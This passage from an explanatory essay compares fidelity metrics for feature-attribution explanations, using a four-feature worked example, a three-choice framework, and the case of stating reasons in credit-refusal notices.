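The proof uses a model with four yes/no features, all equal to 1 in the input. The score is 20, and masking features 1, 2, 3 and 4 one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Keeping only features 1 and 2 gives a score of 1, only 2 and 3 gives 7, only 3 and 4 gives 6, and only 1 and 4 gives 5. The table compares three explanations, using the top two features for sufficiency and comprehensiveness and single-feature changes for infidelity:

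| Attributions | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each metric. Removing feature 3 or feature 4 alone changes the score little because each can partly substitute for the other, but the score drops sharply when both are missing.

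Dividing the scores by 20 turns them into probabilities, so we can add a label-flip test. With two classes, the label changes when the probability falls below one half. Masking the top two features flips the label for all three explanations, so the test can't distinguish them. Masking just the top feature flips it only for the explanation in the first row.

### The three choices behind a metric

Shanklin and colleagues describe a fidelity metric by three choices: which altered inputs it compares with the original, how it assesses the model's response to each, and how it aggregates the assessments. In their notation,

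$$\mathrm{Faith}(e;x,s)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\big[\ell(\omega;s)\big]$$

where *ν* chooses the comparisons *ω*, *ℓ* assesses them and 𝒜 aggregates. They express eight metrics in this form. ROAR falls outside it because it changes the model. The label-flip test isn't among the eight, but it fits:

| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | Squared error of the predicted change in score | Mean |
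| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Fall in score, paired with the summed attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Top features deleted | Fall in score | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Only the top features kept | Fall in score, with the sign reversed | Mean |
| Label-flip test | Top-k features masked | 1 if the label changes, otherwise 0 | Mean |

With more than two classes, the score for the label-flip test has to be the model's output for the predicted class minus its highest output for any other class, since the label changes when that difference becomes negative.

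With two classes, one input and the same masking, label flips and comprehensiveness can't reverse each other's rankings. A larger fall in probability is at least as likely to cross the boundary, so the flip test can only add ties. The rankings can disagree when scores are averaged over several inputs. Suppose the predicted class has a probability of 0.99 on one input and 0.55 on another. Method A lowers the first to 0.51 and leaves the second alone, while method B leaves the first alone and lowers the second to 0.45. Method A has the larger average fall, 0.24 against 0.05, but only method B flips a label.

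### Reasons for refusing credit

When a US creditor refuses a loan, the official interpretation of the rules requires the reasons given to the applicant to describe factors the creditor actually considered or scored, but it doesn't prescribe a method for choosing them. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo. It groups related features into factors, then uses Shapley values to divide among these factors the difference in predicted risk between the applicant and an approved reference profile. The factors with the largest shares become the stated reasons.

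This procedure requires choosing a reference profile, among other things. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval threshold, because the notice should tell applicants where they fell short of qualifying. One of the regulator's example methods also compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure permits a profile near the threshold, but its published illustration uses a more favorable one, at the 75th percentile of each feature.

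Joint effects are harder to attribute to single factors. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to the applicant's risk score (the log-odds of default), but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice that lists the top two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. An applicant relying on the notice would have no reason to check that figure, even if it was wrong.

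A label-flip test doesn't settle which notice is better. If the applicant's score has to fall by 3.5 for approval, correcting credit use alone reverses the decision, but correcting late payments alone doesn't. If it has to fall by 5, correcting the two factors in the notice reverses the decision, but correcting the two interacting ones doesn't. Ranking factors by their individual effects doesn't always work either. When two factors are bad and either is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so each has an individual effect of zero.

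*The Attribution Impossibility* suggests averaging over many models and naming correlated factors, such as income and debt-to-income ratio, as joint reasons. This would make these notices more consistent when a model is retrained. But if the model that refused the applicant used only income, a joint reason seems hard to reconcile with the requirement to describe the factors actually scored.

### Whether context can settle the choice

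Shanklin and colleagues conclude that fidelity is an incompletely specified requirement. An explanation has to be accurate, but a list of features could mean either that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. Evaluators have to choose which claim to test based on the explanation's purpose. Shanklin and colleagues contrast this with the harsher conclusion of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who found that some fidelity metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

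The four-feature example supports the argument from context, since each of the three metrics correctly tests a different claim. But context can't justify a metric that fails to test its own claim. For example, no purpose could justify the reversed reading of the fidelity score in the audit of malnutrition models. Yet the audit's formula meets all the formal conditions that Shanklin and colleagues set for a fidelity metric, as does a label-flip test whose replacement value pushes every input into one class. Meeting those conditions therefore doesn't show that a metric is valid.

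Context may also leave the choice of metric open. In the credit case, it favors a reference near the approval threshold, but Shanklin and colleagues find competing considerations on how to treat joint effects and don't resolve them. A lender could then pick whichever metric favors the reasons it prefers to give. Shanklin and colleagues recommend that evaluators report and justify their choices, which would at least let an auditor challenge them.
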